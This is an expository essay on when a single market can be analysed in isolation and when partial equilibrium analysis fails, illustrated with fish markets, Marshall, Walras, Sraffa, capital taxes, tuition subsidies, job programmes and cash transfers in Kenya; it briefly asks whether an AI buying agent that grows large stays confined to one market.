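# Large actors and the limits of analysing one market in isolation

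## What it means to study one market and hold the rest fixed

Partial equilibrium analysis is the study of one market on the assumption that prices elsewhere, people's incomes and the rules of trade stay the same. General equilibrium analysis drops that assumption and lets all markets and incomes adjust together. Most everyday economic reasoning is partial. For example, someone who predicts how a new bridge will change ferry fares does not usually work out its effect on the price of bread.

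Studying one market while holding the rest fixed can lead to two kinds of error, either of which can occur without the other. The analysis may be wrong about the market under study because something outside it changed and affected it in turn. It may also miss what happened outside that market.

### Supply, demand and elasticity in a fish market

Fish has been a favourite example among economists since the nineteenth century, and the Fulton Fish Market in New York supplied unusually good data. In *The Fulton Fish Market*, Kathryn Graddy (2006) used one dealer's records of whiting, an inexpensive white fish, for 111 trading days between December 1991 and May 1992.

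Supply is the quantity that sellers offer at each price, and demand is the quantity that buyers want at each price. If the price is too high, some sellers can't find buyers and lower it. If it is too low, some buyers can't get what they want and offer more. The two quantities are equal at the equilibrium price. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines an equilibrium as an outcome that persists unless an outside force disturbs it. At Fulton the outside force was mostly the weather. Wind and waves make whiting hard to catch, so less of it arrived after a storm and the price rose. The dealer sold 6,335 pounds on an average day, and 2,371 pounds more on clear days than on stormy ones. The average price was 33 cents a pound on one Friday in May 1992 and $1.75 the following Friday.

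Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent change in price or income. It is hard to measure because a high price may mean that fish is scarce or that buyers are unusually keen. Graddy therefore used only the part of the price variation that storms explain. A storm off Long Island reduces the catch but doesn't change how much whiting people in Manhattan want, so when a storm moves the price, the change in sales shows how buyers respond. The estimated elasticity was about −1, which means that buyers take about 10 percent less if the price rises by 10 percent. A plain comparison of prices and quantities had given −0.54, about half as much. The storm-based estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything between roughly −0.1 and −2.

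The difference between an elasticity of −1 and one of −0.5 also matters outside the fish market. At −1, buyers spend about the same total on whiting whatever the weather, so they have about as much left for everything else. At −0.5, a 10 percent price rise increases their spending on whiting by nearly 5 percent, and they have to take that money from other purchases or savings. The elasticity of demand in one market therefore partly determines how much a price change there affects other markets.

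A price taker is an actor that treats prices as given because its own trades barely move them. A shop that bought a single 60-pound box took about 1 percent of the dealer's daily sales and could reasonably consider itself a price taker. Price impact is the change in a market price caused by an actor's own trades, and for such a shop it was close to zero. The dealers, however, were not price takers. Only six major ones carried whiting, they quoted prices privately, and Graddy found that white buyers paid 6.3 cents a pound more than Asian buyers for fish of the same type and quality. According to CORE Econ, the textbook conditions rarely hold in full, and price-taking is an approximation that is good enough in some markets and poor in others.

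### Marshall's pound

Graddy's estimate leaves out a great deal, including rents, wages and the price of beef. The English economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic defence of such omissions in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. He argued that people have limited powers and must break a complex question into pieces. The economist takes the disturbing causes "whose wanderings happen to be inconvenient" and shuts them up for a time in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus". The Latin phrase means "other things equal". *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) explains that "pound" has the same sense as in "impoundment", an enclosure, as for stray animals. The excluded causes still exist, and the economist brings more of them back into the analysis at each later step.

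Marshall illustrates this method with a fishing industry over three lengths of time. Over the shortest, from day to day, the price moves with the weather. Here he holds the wider economy fixed because it changes too slowly to shift the level around which the price moves from one morning to the next.

Suppose that a cattle disease makes meat scarce and dangerous for a year or two, and people turn to fish. We can hold the weather fixed, since good and bad days cancel out, and also the number of people brought up as seafarers, which hardly changes in two years. We still have to consider whether good fishing wages will keep sailors at home to fish instead of signing on to a ship, and which old boats their owners can adapt for fishing. Extra fish from these sources costs more to catch, so the price rises.

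Finally, if the new taste for fish lasts a generation, young people train as fishermen, and boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale and organise better. Unless the sea begins to run out of fish, the price ends up lower than it was before demand grew.

More demand raises or lowers the price, depending on what is held fixed. Both answers can be correct, over different lengths of time. Marshall acknowledged that narrowing an issue allows a more exact treatment but makes it correspond "less closely" to real life. He also compares the laws of economics to the laws of the tides rather than to the exact law of gravitation. People can calculate when the tide will probably be highest at London Bridge, but heavy rain in the upper Thames valley can prove them wrong.

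### Walras and all markets at once

In *Elements of Theoretical Economics*, first published in 1874, the French economist Léon Walras wrote down equations for many markets together. Most economists before him had studied markets separately, looking at the price of cloth in the cloth market and rents in the land market.

In modern notation, let p₁, …, pₙ be the prices of n goods, and let zᵢ be the excess demand for good i, meaning the quantity that buyers want minus the quantity that sellers offer. If fish is good 1, a one-market analysis looks for the price at which

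z₁(p₁; p̄₂, …, p̄ₙ) = 0,

where the bars mark prices that the analyst holds fixed. Walras's approach requires

zᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) = 0 for every i from 1 to n.

The equation for beef now includes the price of fish, and vice versa. Incomes are also part of the system, because people earn them by selling their labour and goods at those same prices.

Extending the analysis from one market to many involves a trade-off, which Franco Donzelli describes in *Marshall vs. Walras on Equilibrium and Disequilibrium* by comparing how the two economists handled a simple economy with two goods. Marshall's traders strike observable bargains in real time, at prices that may differ from one deal to the next. In an earlier version of the paper, Donzelli argues that this account cannot be formally extended to many markets. Walras's account extends to any number of goods, but it rules out trade at any prices except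 the equilibrium ones, so the approach to equilibrium is a notional process that nobody could observe. It was also hard to prove that Walras's equations have a solution. Abraham Wald gave the first rigorous proof in 1936, and Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie gave more general ones in the 1950s. As the economics blog Uneasy Money points out, such a proof does not establish that an actual economy would reach the solution.

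Walras also argued against studying markets in isolation, because a price change in one market moves prices in others, and these in turn affect the first. The economist Ekkehart Schlicht (1985), in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*, replies that the same argument counts against general equilibrium theory. A model of every market still takes tastes, technology and institutions as given, and economic events change those too. Schlicht seems to be right, though a general equilibrium model does hold fewer things fixed than Marshall's model of a fish market.

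### Three things that "other things equal" can freeze

The phrase sounds like a single assumption. In practice it covers at least three, and they fail in different circumstances.

Some things do stay fixed for the period of study, such as the number of harbours on Long Island from one Friday to the next. A related assumption is that no second shock arrives from outside. Fabio Cerina (2005), in *Marshall's ceteris paribus in a dynamic framework*, calls this the exogenous clause: the analyst treats the cattle disease as the first and last shock, and supposes that no war or unexpected tax will intervene before the fish market has settled. The longer the market takes to adjust, the more likely this assumption is to fail, though the fish market itself does not cause such shocks.

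Other things move, but too slowly to matter. Cerina's way of making this exact is to split the variables into x, the fast ones under study (the price of fish, say), and α, the slow ones (the number of trained fishermen). Each may influence the other:

dx/dt = f(x, α) and dα/dt = g(x, α).

Let x(t) be the path that the fast variables follow, and x̃(t) the path they would follow if α stayed frozen at its starting value. Freezing α is acceptable while the distance between the two paths, ‖x(t) − x̃(t)‖, stays below a tolerance δ. The short run ends when the distance first reaches δ. No general rule sets δ. A restaurant ordering for the weekend can tolerate errors that would ruin someone financing a trawler. For longer periods, Cerina finds a different method in Marshall. The analyst follows the slow variables as they move and assumes that the fast ones have already settled at the levels the slow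 ones imply.

The analyst also ignores some things that react quickly. When people switch from beef to fish, for example, butchers earn less, which affects how much fish they buy themselves. The analyst can't justify this omission by saying the effect is slow. Schlicht's distinction between two kinds of isolation helps identify which omissions are harmless. Isolation is "substantive" if the neglected influence is too weak to upset the result. It is "hypothetical" if the influence is important and the analyst has set it aside to make the problem manageable. Hypothetical isolation is a respectable step towards a fuller answer, but it becomes a problem when someone stops there and uses the result as a forecast.

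An actor's size strongly affects whether the reactions left out of a one-market analysis are small enough to ignore. It usually has little effect on whether an outside event, such as a war, breaks out while the fish market is settling.

### Weak coupling, spillovers and feedback

In the early 1960s, the American economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave a general reason why one-market analysis can work even though everything is connected. He argued that in many complicated systems, interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His examples included a building where good insulation separates the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room in hours and across the building in days, so one can study a single room by itself over an afternoon. Parts are weakly coupled when the link between them is so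 slight that one can study each alone to a good approximation. Whiting and school shoes are weakly coupled through household budgets, and almost anybody would ignore the link. In Cerina's equations, the coupling is weak when x has little influence on g, the motion of the frozen variables. Cerina considers complete independence far too much to ask for, so an approximation is usually the best one can get.

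A spillover is any effect a market has on other markets or people. Feedback is a spillover that returns to change the original market. Fulton probably had both. Graddy reports that when whiting was cheap relative to other fish, fishermen went after other species, which is a spillover into the markets for those species. One would then expect whiting catches to fall and the price to recover, which is feedback.

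A pecuniary externality is a gain or loss to third parties that reaches them only through a change in prices. If a hotel chain starts to buy whiting by the truckload, a fry shop in Harlem pays more for the fish in its sandwiches, though the shop and the chain have never dealt with each other. (Smoke from a neighbouring smokehouse would be an externality too, but it harms the shop directly and so is not pecuniary.)

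Spillovers into other markets make a forecast about the market under study wrong only if they feed back into that market. An economist could therefore predict the price of whiting perfectly while missing a spillover such as the closure of a fry shop.

Some markets are, from the start, too strongly coupled to the rest of the economy to be studied in isolation. According to Uneasy Money's *The Walras-Marshall Divide in Neoclassical Theory, Part II* (2021), John Maynard Keynes recognised this about labour. The labour market accounts for roughly half the earnings of the economy, so when conditions there change, everything else changes as well, and "other things equal" cannot hold. Fishermen also spend what they earn, but there are too few of them for their spending to noticeably affect other markets. Weak coupling therefore depends in part on how much of the economy passes through a market, or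 through a single actor in it, and that amount can grow.

Suppose a company deploys an AI system to buy fish for one restaurant. The company expects the system's aims and effects to stay inside a confined economic domain, meaning one market or task area. At that scale they mostly will, as a human buyer's would. Now suppose copies of the system come to buy food for most of the restaurants in a country, and running them takes electricity and computer chips that other industries also want. The task is the same. When a system with a task in one market grows, does that market stay weakly enough coupled to others to count as a separate domain?

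## When one market can be analysed alone

Whether a market, such as restaurant food, is separate enough to study alone depends on a few conditions, which are best stated before making a forecast. If a government predicts that a policy will revive the economy and no recovery follows, its advisers can always blame some special event. Schlicht observes that this excuse is available for any prediction made with other things equal. A correct prediction isn't conclusive either. England prospered after it adopted free trade, but it was also building railways and burning far more coal at the time.

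Four conditions matter most for analysing one market alone. The price under study should have little effect on people's real incomes. Its effects on other markets should have little effect in turn on the market under study. Whatever the analysis holds fixed should stay nearly fixed for the length of the forecast. The industry should not compete with others for scarce inputs.

### An economy where one market is enough

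There is one kind of economy in which studying a single market gives the complete answer. It has two goods. One is fish, say, and the other is the numeraire, the good in whose units all prices and profits are measured. We can think of the numeraire as money for everything else. Each person's satisfaction is

u = m + v(q),

where m is the numeraire left after buying fish, q is the quantity of fish, and v(q) is what that fish is worth to the buyer in numeraire units. Each extra pound adds less than the one before. Economists call this kind of utility function quasi-linear, because it is linear in one of the goods.

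A buyer keeps buying until the next pound of fish is worth its price to her, so v′(q) = p. Income does not appear in this equation. If v(q) = 4q − q²/2, for example, she buys 4 − p pounds whether she earns $100 a week or $1,000, provided she can afford it. She spends any extra income on the numeraire. The fish sellers' own demand for fish doesn't depend on their income either, so a high price that makes them richer doesn't shift anyone's demand for fish.

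The numeraire market needs no separate analysis. The value of each person's purchases must equal their income, so p·z₁ + z₀ = 0, where p is the price of fish and z₁ and z₀ are the excess demands for fish and the numeraire. When the fish market clears, the numeraire market therefore clears too.

According to *On the Uniqueness and Stability of the Equilibrium Price in Quasi-Linear Economies* (2022), this two-good economy is the foundation general equilibrium theory provides for partial equilibrium theory. It has only one equilibrium price. That price is globally stable, meaning that the market reaches it from any starting price if the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. Neither property is guaranteed in a general economy with many goods. Debreu thought economists could learn little from theory about how many equilibria such an economy has, and many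 economists now agree.

Real preferences are not exactly quasi-linear. A person who lost nine tenths of her income would probably eat a different amount of fish. The size of such income effects is what matters in practice.

### Income effects and budget shares

When a good becomes dearer, people buy less of it for two reasons. Other goods are now relatively cheaper, and the buyers are also poorer, since their money no longer goes as far. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky separated the two responses in 1915. In elasticities, his relation is

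ε = εᶜ − s·η.

Here ε is the ordinary elasticity of demand, the kind Graddy estimated for whiting. The compensated elasticity, εᶜ, is what the elasticity would be if buyers received just enough extra income to make up for the price rise. The budget share, s, is the fraction of income buyers spend on the good, and η is the income elasticity.

The product s·η is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on this good, so it measures how strongly the market depends on what happens to incomes elsewhere.

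Suppose that εᶜ is −0.5 and η is 1. If fish takes 1 percent of the budget, its ordinary elasticity is −0.51. If rent takes 30 percent, as it might, its ordinary elasticity is −0.80. An analyst who ignored the income effect would understate the response by about 2 percent for fish and by more than a third for rent. With these shares, a household with an income of $50,000 spends $500 on fish and $15,000 on rent. A 10 percent rise in the price of fish costs it at most $50, which it will hardly notice. The same percentage rise in rent costs it up to $1,500, or 3 percent of its income, and it will probably cut back on many other things.

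A large budget share can even reverse the slope of the demand curve. A poor family might spend half its budget on a staple food and buy more of it as the family gets poorer, because it can no longer afford meat. With s = 0.5, η = −1 and εᶜ = −0.3, the ordinary elasticity is +0.2, so the family buys more of the staple when the price rises.

So far the household has only been a buyer. A price rise also makes people richer if they own or sell the good. Novshek and Sonnenschein, in *General Equilibrium with Free Entry*, give the wage as an example of a price that changes wealth in this way. If a fraction e of a household's income comes from selling the good, Slutsky's relation becomes

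ε = εᶜ − (s − e)·η.

A fisherman who earns all his income from whiting and spends 1 percent of it on whiting eats more whiting when its price rises. With the same elasticities as before, his response is −0.5 + 0.99 = +0.49. There are too few such fishermen to affect the demand curve at Fulton. But most households sell labour, which is one reason Keynes thought nobody could study the labour market with everything else held equal.

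### How small a good has to be

Marshall believed that income effects are small when people spend a small part of their income on a good. Vives (1987), in *Small Income Effects*, turned this into a theorem about how fast the effects shrink as the number of goods, n, grows. Under certain assumptions about preferences and prices, when a consumer's income rises by one dollar, the vector of changes in their purchases has a length of order 1/√n.

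A simple case shows where the square root comes from. If every good costs a dollar and the consumer spreads the extra dollar evenly, purchases of each good rise by 1/n. The length of the list is then √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 goods and 0.01 with 10,000. Without the assumptions, the income effect need not shrink as the number of goods grows. If a household puts the whole extra dollar into a larger flat, its income effect stays the same size however many other goods are on sale.

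The theorem implies that demand slopes downward if there are enough goods, which rules out the staple food in the example above. It is also useful for measuring deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax or another price distortion prevents worthwhile trades. The exact measure uses the compensated demand curve, which economists rarely observe, so they usually use the ordinary curve instead. For a change in a single price, Vives shows that the percentage error from this substitution falls to zero at least as fast as 1/√n. This rate alone does not give the size of the error for a particular tax on a particular good.

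Vives made assumptions about the utility function that another function representing the same preferences could fail to satisfy. Hayashi (2008) replaced them with a condition that refers only to how people rank bundles of goods. The paper also gives a condition under which preferences between one good and a composite of many others approach quasi-linearity as the number of goods grows. The two-good economy can therefore approximate an economy with many goods.

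A good must be negligibly small to have no income effect, but a consumer doesn't care about a negligibly small good, so it seems to make no sense to ask what she would pay for it. Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, calls this a conceptual dilemma of partial equilibrium analysis and resolves it with a continuum of commodities, like the points on a line.

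A single point on a steel rod has no weight, but the rod has a density there, which can vary from point to point. In Hayashi's limit, willingness to pay for one commodity is a density of this kind. It remains well defined as the commodity's share of the budget goes to zero, and it has no income effects. This solves the logical problem by giving an exact relationship between the two kinds of analysis. We still have to check budget shares and income elasticities to find out whether fish or rent is close enough to the limit.

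### Feedback between two markets

Goods with small budget shares can still be strongly linked in other ways. Fish and beef, for example, may each take 1 percent of a household's budget and be close substitutes.

Let p₁ be the percentage change in the price of fish and p₂ the percentage change in the price of beef. A storm would raise the price of fish by d if nothing else changed. Some buyers then switch to beef, whose price rises by b percent for each percent on fish. Dearer beef sends some of them back, which raises the price of fish by a percent for each percent on beef. So

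p₁ = d + a·p₂ and p₂ = b·p₁.

Putting the equation for beef into the one for fish gives p₁ = d + ab·p₁, and therefore

p₁ = d/(1 − ab) and p₂ = bd/(1 − ab).

A one-market analysis holds the price of beef fixed and predicts p₁ = d. The full answer adds the later rounds, d + ab·d + (ab)²·d and so on, as the effect passes to beef and back again. These rounds die out only if ab lies between −1 and 1. Here are the results for a storm that would by itself raise the price of fish by 10 percent:

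| a | b | One-market forecast for fish | Actual change in fish | Actual change in beef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 10% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

When both links are 0.1, the forecast for the price of fish is off by about 1 percent of the true change, an error most people would accept. When both are 0.7, the true change is nearly double the forecast, and the price of beef rises by more than the storm alone would have raised the price of fish.

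The last row has a strong link from fish to beef and a very weak one back. The forecast for fish is again almost perfect, but the price of beef rises by 7 percent. The forecasting error depends on the product ab, while the change in the price of beef is about b·d. If a were zero, the forecast would have no error, but the price of beef would still rise by 7 percent.

A market can therefore be predicted accurately even if it affects other markets. Someone who forecasts fish prices correctly for ten years has good evidence that little feedback returns to the fish market, but almost no evidence about b or about the many other markets where small spillovers might add up. That evidence has to come from prices in those other markets, such as the price of beef.

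Schlicht calls the absence of significant feedback "causal isolation". The German economist Walter Eucken had required that economic events should not *directly* influence the facts an economist takes as given. Schlicht rightly includes indirect influences too, since in this example the storm's effect returns to the fish market through the beef market. But feedback is acceptable if it is too weak to destroy the result for the market under study, as it would be for the fish market in the last row.

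### Weak links over time

The two equations above don't include time, but a link takes time to work, and one that has little effect in a week may have a large effect over a year.

Even without feedback, an analysis of one market can fail because of timing. The price of fish moves towards an equilibrium that depends on things the analyst holds fixed, and if those things change quickly, the equilibrium moves too. Schlicht compares the price to a missile whose target may be travelling faster than it is. If the equilibrium moves faster than the price, a forecast that the price will reach it is wrong, even though the price is always moving towards it.

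Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, show how long an analyst can ignore weak links in systems where today's values depend linearly on yesterday's. The analyst divides the variables into weakly linked sets and studies each set as if the others did not exist. For a limited time the results are approximately right in every respect. In the long run the neglected influences accumulate and the predicted levels become wrong, but the proportions among the variables within a set stay close to those predicted. Fisher and Ando extend a result that Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had proved for sets with only weak links in either direction.

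Suppose two towns each have two fishmongers. Every week, each fishmonger sets his new price to a weighted average of last week's prices, with 69 percent of the weight on his own, 30 percent on his neighbour's and 1 percent on the average in the other town. In the first town, the fishmongers start at $1.20 and $0.80 a pound. In the second, both start at $2.00.

Someone who studies the first town alone predicts that both of its fishmongers will settle at $1.00. After five weeks their prices differ by less than half a cent and average $1.05, so the forecast is good. After a year the average is about $1.33, a third above the forecast, and still rising towards $1.50. But the prediction that the two fishmongers will charge the same price remains just as accurate.

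This long-run result is useful for some questions, such as how two shops in the same street compare, but it doesn't help a restaurant budget for next year's fish.

Fisher and Ando's extension covers systems in which influence is strong in one direction and weak in the other, and the conclusions are much the same. One example is a group of arms races, where countries in one race may also respond to the stocks of weapons in another. The fish and beef markets would be such a system if b were large and a were small. An economist could then study fish without beef for a time, but would have to include fish when studying beef.

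The theorems require the links between markets to be "sufficiently weak", and Fisher and Ando explain that how weak depends on how close an approximation one wants. For any standard short of perfection, some link strength above zero is weak enough. This standard resembles the tolerance δ in Cerina's account of Marshall. Someone still has to measure the actual link between two markets to determine whether it is weak enough.

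Strictly speaking, they also apply only to linear systems. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found similar results for the long-run behaviour of one class of nonlinear price systems, those in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

### Sraffa's dilemma

In 1926 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa argued that the conditions for one-market analysis conflict with one of its most familiar tools, the rising supply curve of a competitive industry. Lazzarini and Brondino, in *Sraffa’s 1920s critique and its relevance for the assessment of mainstream microeconomics*, identify two kinds of independence that Marshall's method needs. Whatever shifts a good's supply curve must not shift its demand curve, and vice versa. Both curves must also be independent of supply and demand for all other goods.

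In the traditional account, an industry's costs rise as it grows because some input, such as land, is available only in a fixed amount, so extra output requires using it more intensively. Sraffa asked how much of that input the industry uses.

Suppose that wheat occupies half of a country's farmland and that wheat growers want to expand by 10 percent. They need another 5 percent of the country's farmland. If rents rise by 2 percent for each extra percent of land demanded, rents go up by 10 percent. If rent makes up 30 percent of the cost of wheat, the cost rises by 3 percent, and the supply curve slopes upward as it does in textbooks. But barley growers pay the same rents. If rent is also 30 percent of their costs, those costs rise by 3 percent too. Barley becomes more expensive, some of its buyers switch to wheat, and the demand curve for wheat shifts, so neither kind of independence holds.

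Suppose hops occupy 1 percent of the farmland. Expanding hop production by 10 percent takes only another 0.1 percent of the farmland, which hop growers can get by outbidding growers of other crops for small plots. Rents rise by 0.2 percent and the cost of hops by 0.06 percent. Other things stay very nearly equal, but the supply curve is practically flat.

An industry that uses much of a shared input raises the costs of other industries, so other things do not stay equal. If it uses little of the input, its own costs are roughly constant and its supply curve is roughly flat.

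Sraffa accepted that an analyst may neglect a slight interdependence, where higher costs in one industry affect prices elsewhere and those prices have a faint effect on demand in the first industry. This effect is the product ab again, with both links small. He objected to neglecting the effects of a shared input, which raises costs in several industries at once and to a similar degree. An analyst who counts the 3 percent rise for wheat but ignores the 3 percent rise for barley leaves out an effect as large as the one included.

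A market can still be analysed alone in one case, where an industry uses the whole of an input that has no other use. The industry's expansion can then raise the price of that input without raising anybody else's costs. Land that is good only for one kind of vine would be an example. Sraffa thought very few goods were like this.

Falling costs raise a similar problem. If the savings from larger output arise inside a single firm, that firm has reason to keep growing until its own sales affect the price, and the market is no longer competitive. Other savings, such as those from better roads, spread over many industries. The method works only for savings that are outside each firm but inside the industry, and Sraffa considered these the rarest. In Marshall's example, the long-run price of fish falls because boatbuilders and netmakers get better at their work as fishing grows. But if the same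 yards also build ferries, ferries become cheaper too, and the savings are no longer confined to fishing.

Sraffa concluded that constant costs are the best simple assumption for a competitive market studied alone. Price then depends on the cost of production, as it did for the classical economists before Marshall. In a letter to Keynes in June 1926, which Lazzarini and Brondino quote, Sraffa said that the connection between cost and quantity was obvious in reality. He argued that Marshall's method for single competitive markets could not take account of it. Some Italian readers misread him as saying that costs really are constant in most industries.

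### Is an approximation enough?

Some economists responded by moving to general equilibrium, though Sraffa doubted that such a complex approach would produce useful results given the state of knowledge at the time. Others dropped the assumption of perfect competition and studied firms that each have some control over their own price, as Sraffa had recommended.

A third group tried to save the supply curve by attributing rising costs to causes inside the firm, and this became the standard textbook treatment. Lazzarini and Brondino do not think it works. In the short run it requires a fixed number of firms, which they find hard to reconcile with competition. In the long run it assumes that a firm becomes ever harder to manage as it grows, which they reject on logical and empirical grounds.

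Marshall's defenders can also reply, more simply, that nobody ever needed exact independence. Cerina, who is not responding to Sraffa, reads Marshall as leaving out disturbing factors because the resulting error was negligible for the purpose at hand. *How to Design Galilean Fall Experiments in Economics* (2022) finds the same attitude in the later economists Trygve Haavelmo, Milton Friedman and Simon, who also start from Marshall's way of dividing up a problem and assume that outside influences are negligible, not strictly constant. Friedman compared this to using the formula for a fall in a vacuum, which works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, despite the air, but badly for a feather.

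Whether wheat can be analysed alone depends on how strongly demand for it responds to the price of barley. Barley has become 3 percent more expensive. If each 1 percent rise in its price raises demand for wheat by 0.2 percent, the analysis neglects a 0.6 percent shift in demand, which most analysts would accept against a planned expansion of 10 percent. If the two grains are such close substitutes that each 1 percent rise increases demand for wheat by 2 percent, the neglected shift is 6 percent and the forecast is of little use.

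A rising supply curve can therefore sometimes be part of a useful one-market forecast, because the forecast only has to be approximately right. But the inconsistency that Sraffa found remains. Even when the forecast for wheat is good, barley growers' costs rise as much as wheat growers' costs do, and a study of wheat alone leaves that out.

Whether one market can be analysed alone also depends on the period. Sraffa was writing about the long run, when producers have had time to reorganise and inputs can move between industries. He thought inputs specific to one industry were rare in the long run, but over a few weeks they are common. A trawler and its crew cannot easily do anything else within a month, so his objection hardly applies to the price of whiting on a stormy Friday. It applies more over ten years, because the crew can find other work and the shipyard can build something else.

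There is also no sharp boundary between hops and wheat. If hop growing spread until it covered 20 percent of the farmland, a further 10 percent expansion would raise rents by 4 percent. Any crop for which rent is 30 percent of costs would then cost 1.2 percent more to grow, twenty times the increase when hops covered 1 percent of the land.

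## What changes when a small intervention becomes a large one

When hop growers with 1 percent of the farmland expanded by a tenth, rents rose by 0.2 percent, too little to matter much in a forecast for hops. But every farmer in the country pays those rents. If total rent is $1 billion a year, the hop growers pay about $1 million for their extra land, and farmers of all kinds pay about $2 million more for the land they already had.

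In *Factor prices may be constant but factor returns are not*, David Bradford (1978) pointed out that tiny effects on many other people can add up to as much as the direct effect. If the intervention grows, the direct effect changes too.

### A tax in one town

Suppose N identical towns share a fixed stock of capital, with k units in each town. Capital moves freely between towns, so it must earn the same after-tax return in all of them. One town now taxes capital at t per unit.

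Some capital leaves. What stays behind is scarcer, and its return before tax rises by some amount x. The capital that left spreads over the other N − 1 towns and lowers the return in each by y. For a small tax, the change in each of these towns is 1/(N − 1) as large as the change in the taxing town, so y = x/(N − 1). Capital stops moving when returns after tax are equal again, which means x − t = −y. Together these give

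x = t(1 − 1/N) and y = t/N.

The return to capital falls by t/N in every town, including the one with the tax. Owners of the Nk units of capital therefore lose t·k in all, which equals the tax revenue. Employers in the taxing town pay t(1 − 1/N) more for each of their k units, and the money comes out of wages, so workers there lose t·k(1 − 1/N). In each of the other towns, capital is cheaper and workers gain t·k/N. Workers in those N − 1 towns gain t·k(1 − 1/N) in total, the same amount that workers in the taxing town lose.

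If one of 100 towns, each with $100 million of capital, taxes its capital at 1 percent a year, the return on capital in all the towns might fall from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. Hardly any investor would notice, but across $10 billion of capital, investors lose $1 million a year. Workers in the taxing town lose $990,000 a year, and workers in the other towns gain $10,000 per town.

An economist who studies only the taxing town would treat the return to capital as fixed and predict that local workers bear the whole $1 million, which is right to within about 1 percent. But if the economist also concludes that capital owners escape the tax because they can move their money, that conclusion is wrong by the full $1 million. With 10,000 towns, the forecast for the taxing town is nearly perfect, but capital owners still lose $1 million.

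Now let m of the N towns adopt the tax. The same steps show that the return falls by t·m/N and that workers in each taxing town lose t·k(1 − m/N). If half the towns tax capital, their workers lose half as much as the first town's workers did. If all of them do, capital can't avoid the tax by moving, so its owners bear the whole tax and wages don't change. Studies of individual towns acting alone could therefore all be correct and still be a bad guide to a national tax.

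### Students and job seekers

College tuition raises the same problem. Economists often estimate how tuition affects enrolment by comparing students in places where it differs. One student's choice doesn't affect what graduates earn, but if a whole country subsidises tuition, more graduates compete for graduate jobs and their pay falls relative to everyone else's. College then becomes less attractive than the comparison suggested.

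In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber estimated the size of this effect with a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s. They simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, funded by a proportional tax. Enrolment rose by 5.3 percent when they held the price of each kind of skill fixed. When they let skill prices adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, less than a tenth as much.

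They also simulated a $5,000 subsidy to see who would gain and lose. It would have drawn 23.6 percent of people into college if skill prices had stayed fixed, but when prices adjusted it drew in 2.5 percent, and another 0.3 percent who would have gone to college no longer did. The other 97 percent made the same choice as before, but the policy still changed their pay. Those who would never go to college earned about $9,500 more over their lives, in present value, because their kind of labour was scarcer, but they lost slightly more than that in tax. Those who would go anyway earned about $7,700 less and paid more tax, though the subsidy left them $420 ahead. An evaluator who used either group as a baseline would mistake the policy's effect on their pay for a background trend.

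The simpler analysis is quite accurate about the pay gain for people whom the subsidy draws into college, but it makes a large error in the number of such people. After ten years of work, their gain is about 29 percent if skill prices are fixed and 25 percent if they adjust.

These results come from a model, and they depend partly on how far ahead students look. If students foresee the fall in graduate pay, enrolment barely rises even at first. If they go by current wages, the short-run response is much closer to the 5.3 percent. But the long-run gap remained under the other assumptions that Heckman and colleagues tried, such as tuition that rises with enrolment.

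In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured this kind of effect directly, using a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers who would get help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose which individuals in each market would get it.

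To see why the first draw matters, take a town with 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies that employers will fill in any case. Without a programme, 40 percent of the job seekers find work. Suppose 50 of them get coaching, and 25 of these and 15 of the other 50 find jobs. An ordinary trial would compare the coached group's 50 percent employment rate with the others' 30 percent and find a gain of 20 points. But compared with having no programme, the coached group gained only 10 points, the others lost 10, and the number of people in work did not change. Only a comparison with towns that had no programme can show this.

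After eight months, job seekers who had received help were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. Crépon and colleagues found that these gains soon faded and came partly at the expense of job seekers outside the programme. The displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. This negative spillover makes the programme look more successful in the usual comparison between job seekers with and without help. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

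### Cash in Kenya and public jobs in India

Spillovers can also be positive. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, roughly three quarters of such a household's annual spending. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, followed 653 villages with some 300,000 people. They randomised across groups of villages and then within each group: in some groups two thirds of the villages received cash, and in others one third did. In the villages that received cash, every household with a thatched roof was eligible, which was about one household in three.

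Eighteen months after the transfers began, both recipients and neighbouring households that had received nothing were spending about 13 percent more than they otherwise would have. Someone who compared only the two groups' spending would have concluded that the cash did almost nothing, although recipients also had more livestock, furniture and other assets. The neighbours' extra money came mostly from wages, because recipients spent their cash at local shops and mills, whose owners then paid out more to workers. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50, counting these later rounds of spending.

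Prices across 61 markets rose by only 0.1 percent on average, although the cash amounted to more than 15 percent of local output in the peak year. Even in the months with the heaviest transfers, prices rose by less than 1 percent. Egger and colleagues speculate that this was because many businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm enterprise saw 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for someone to bring grain can serve more people without hiring anybody or charging more.

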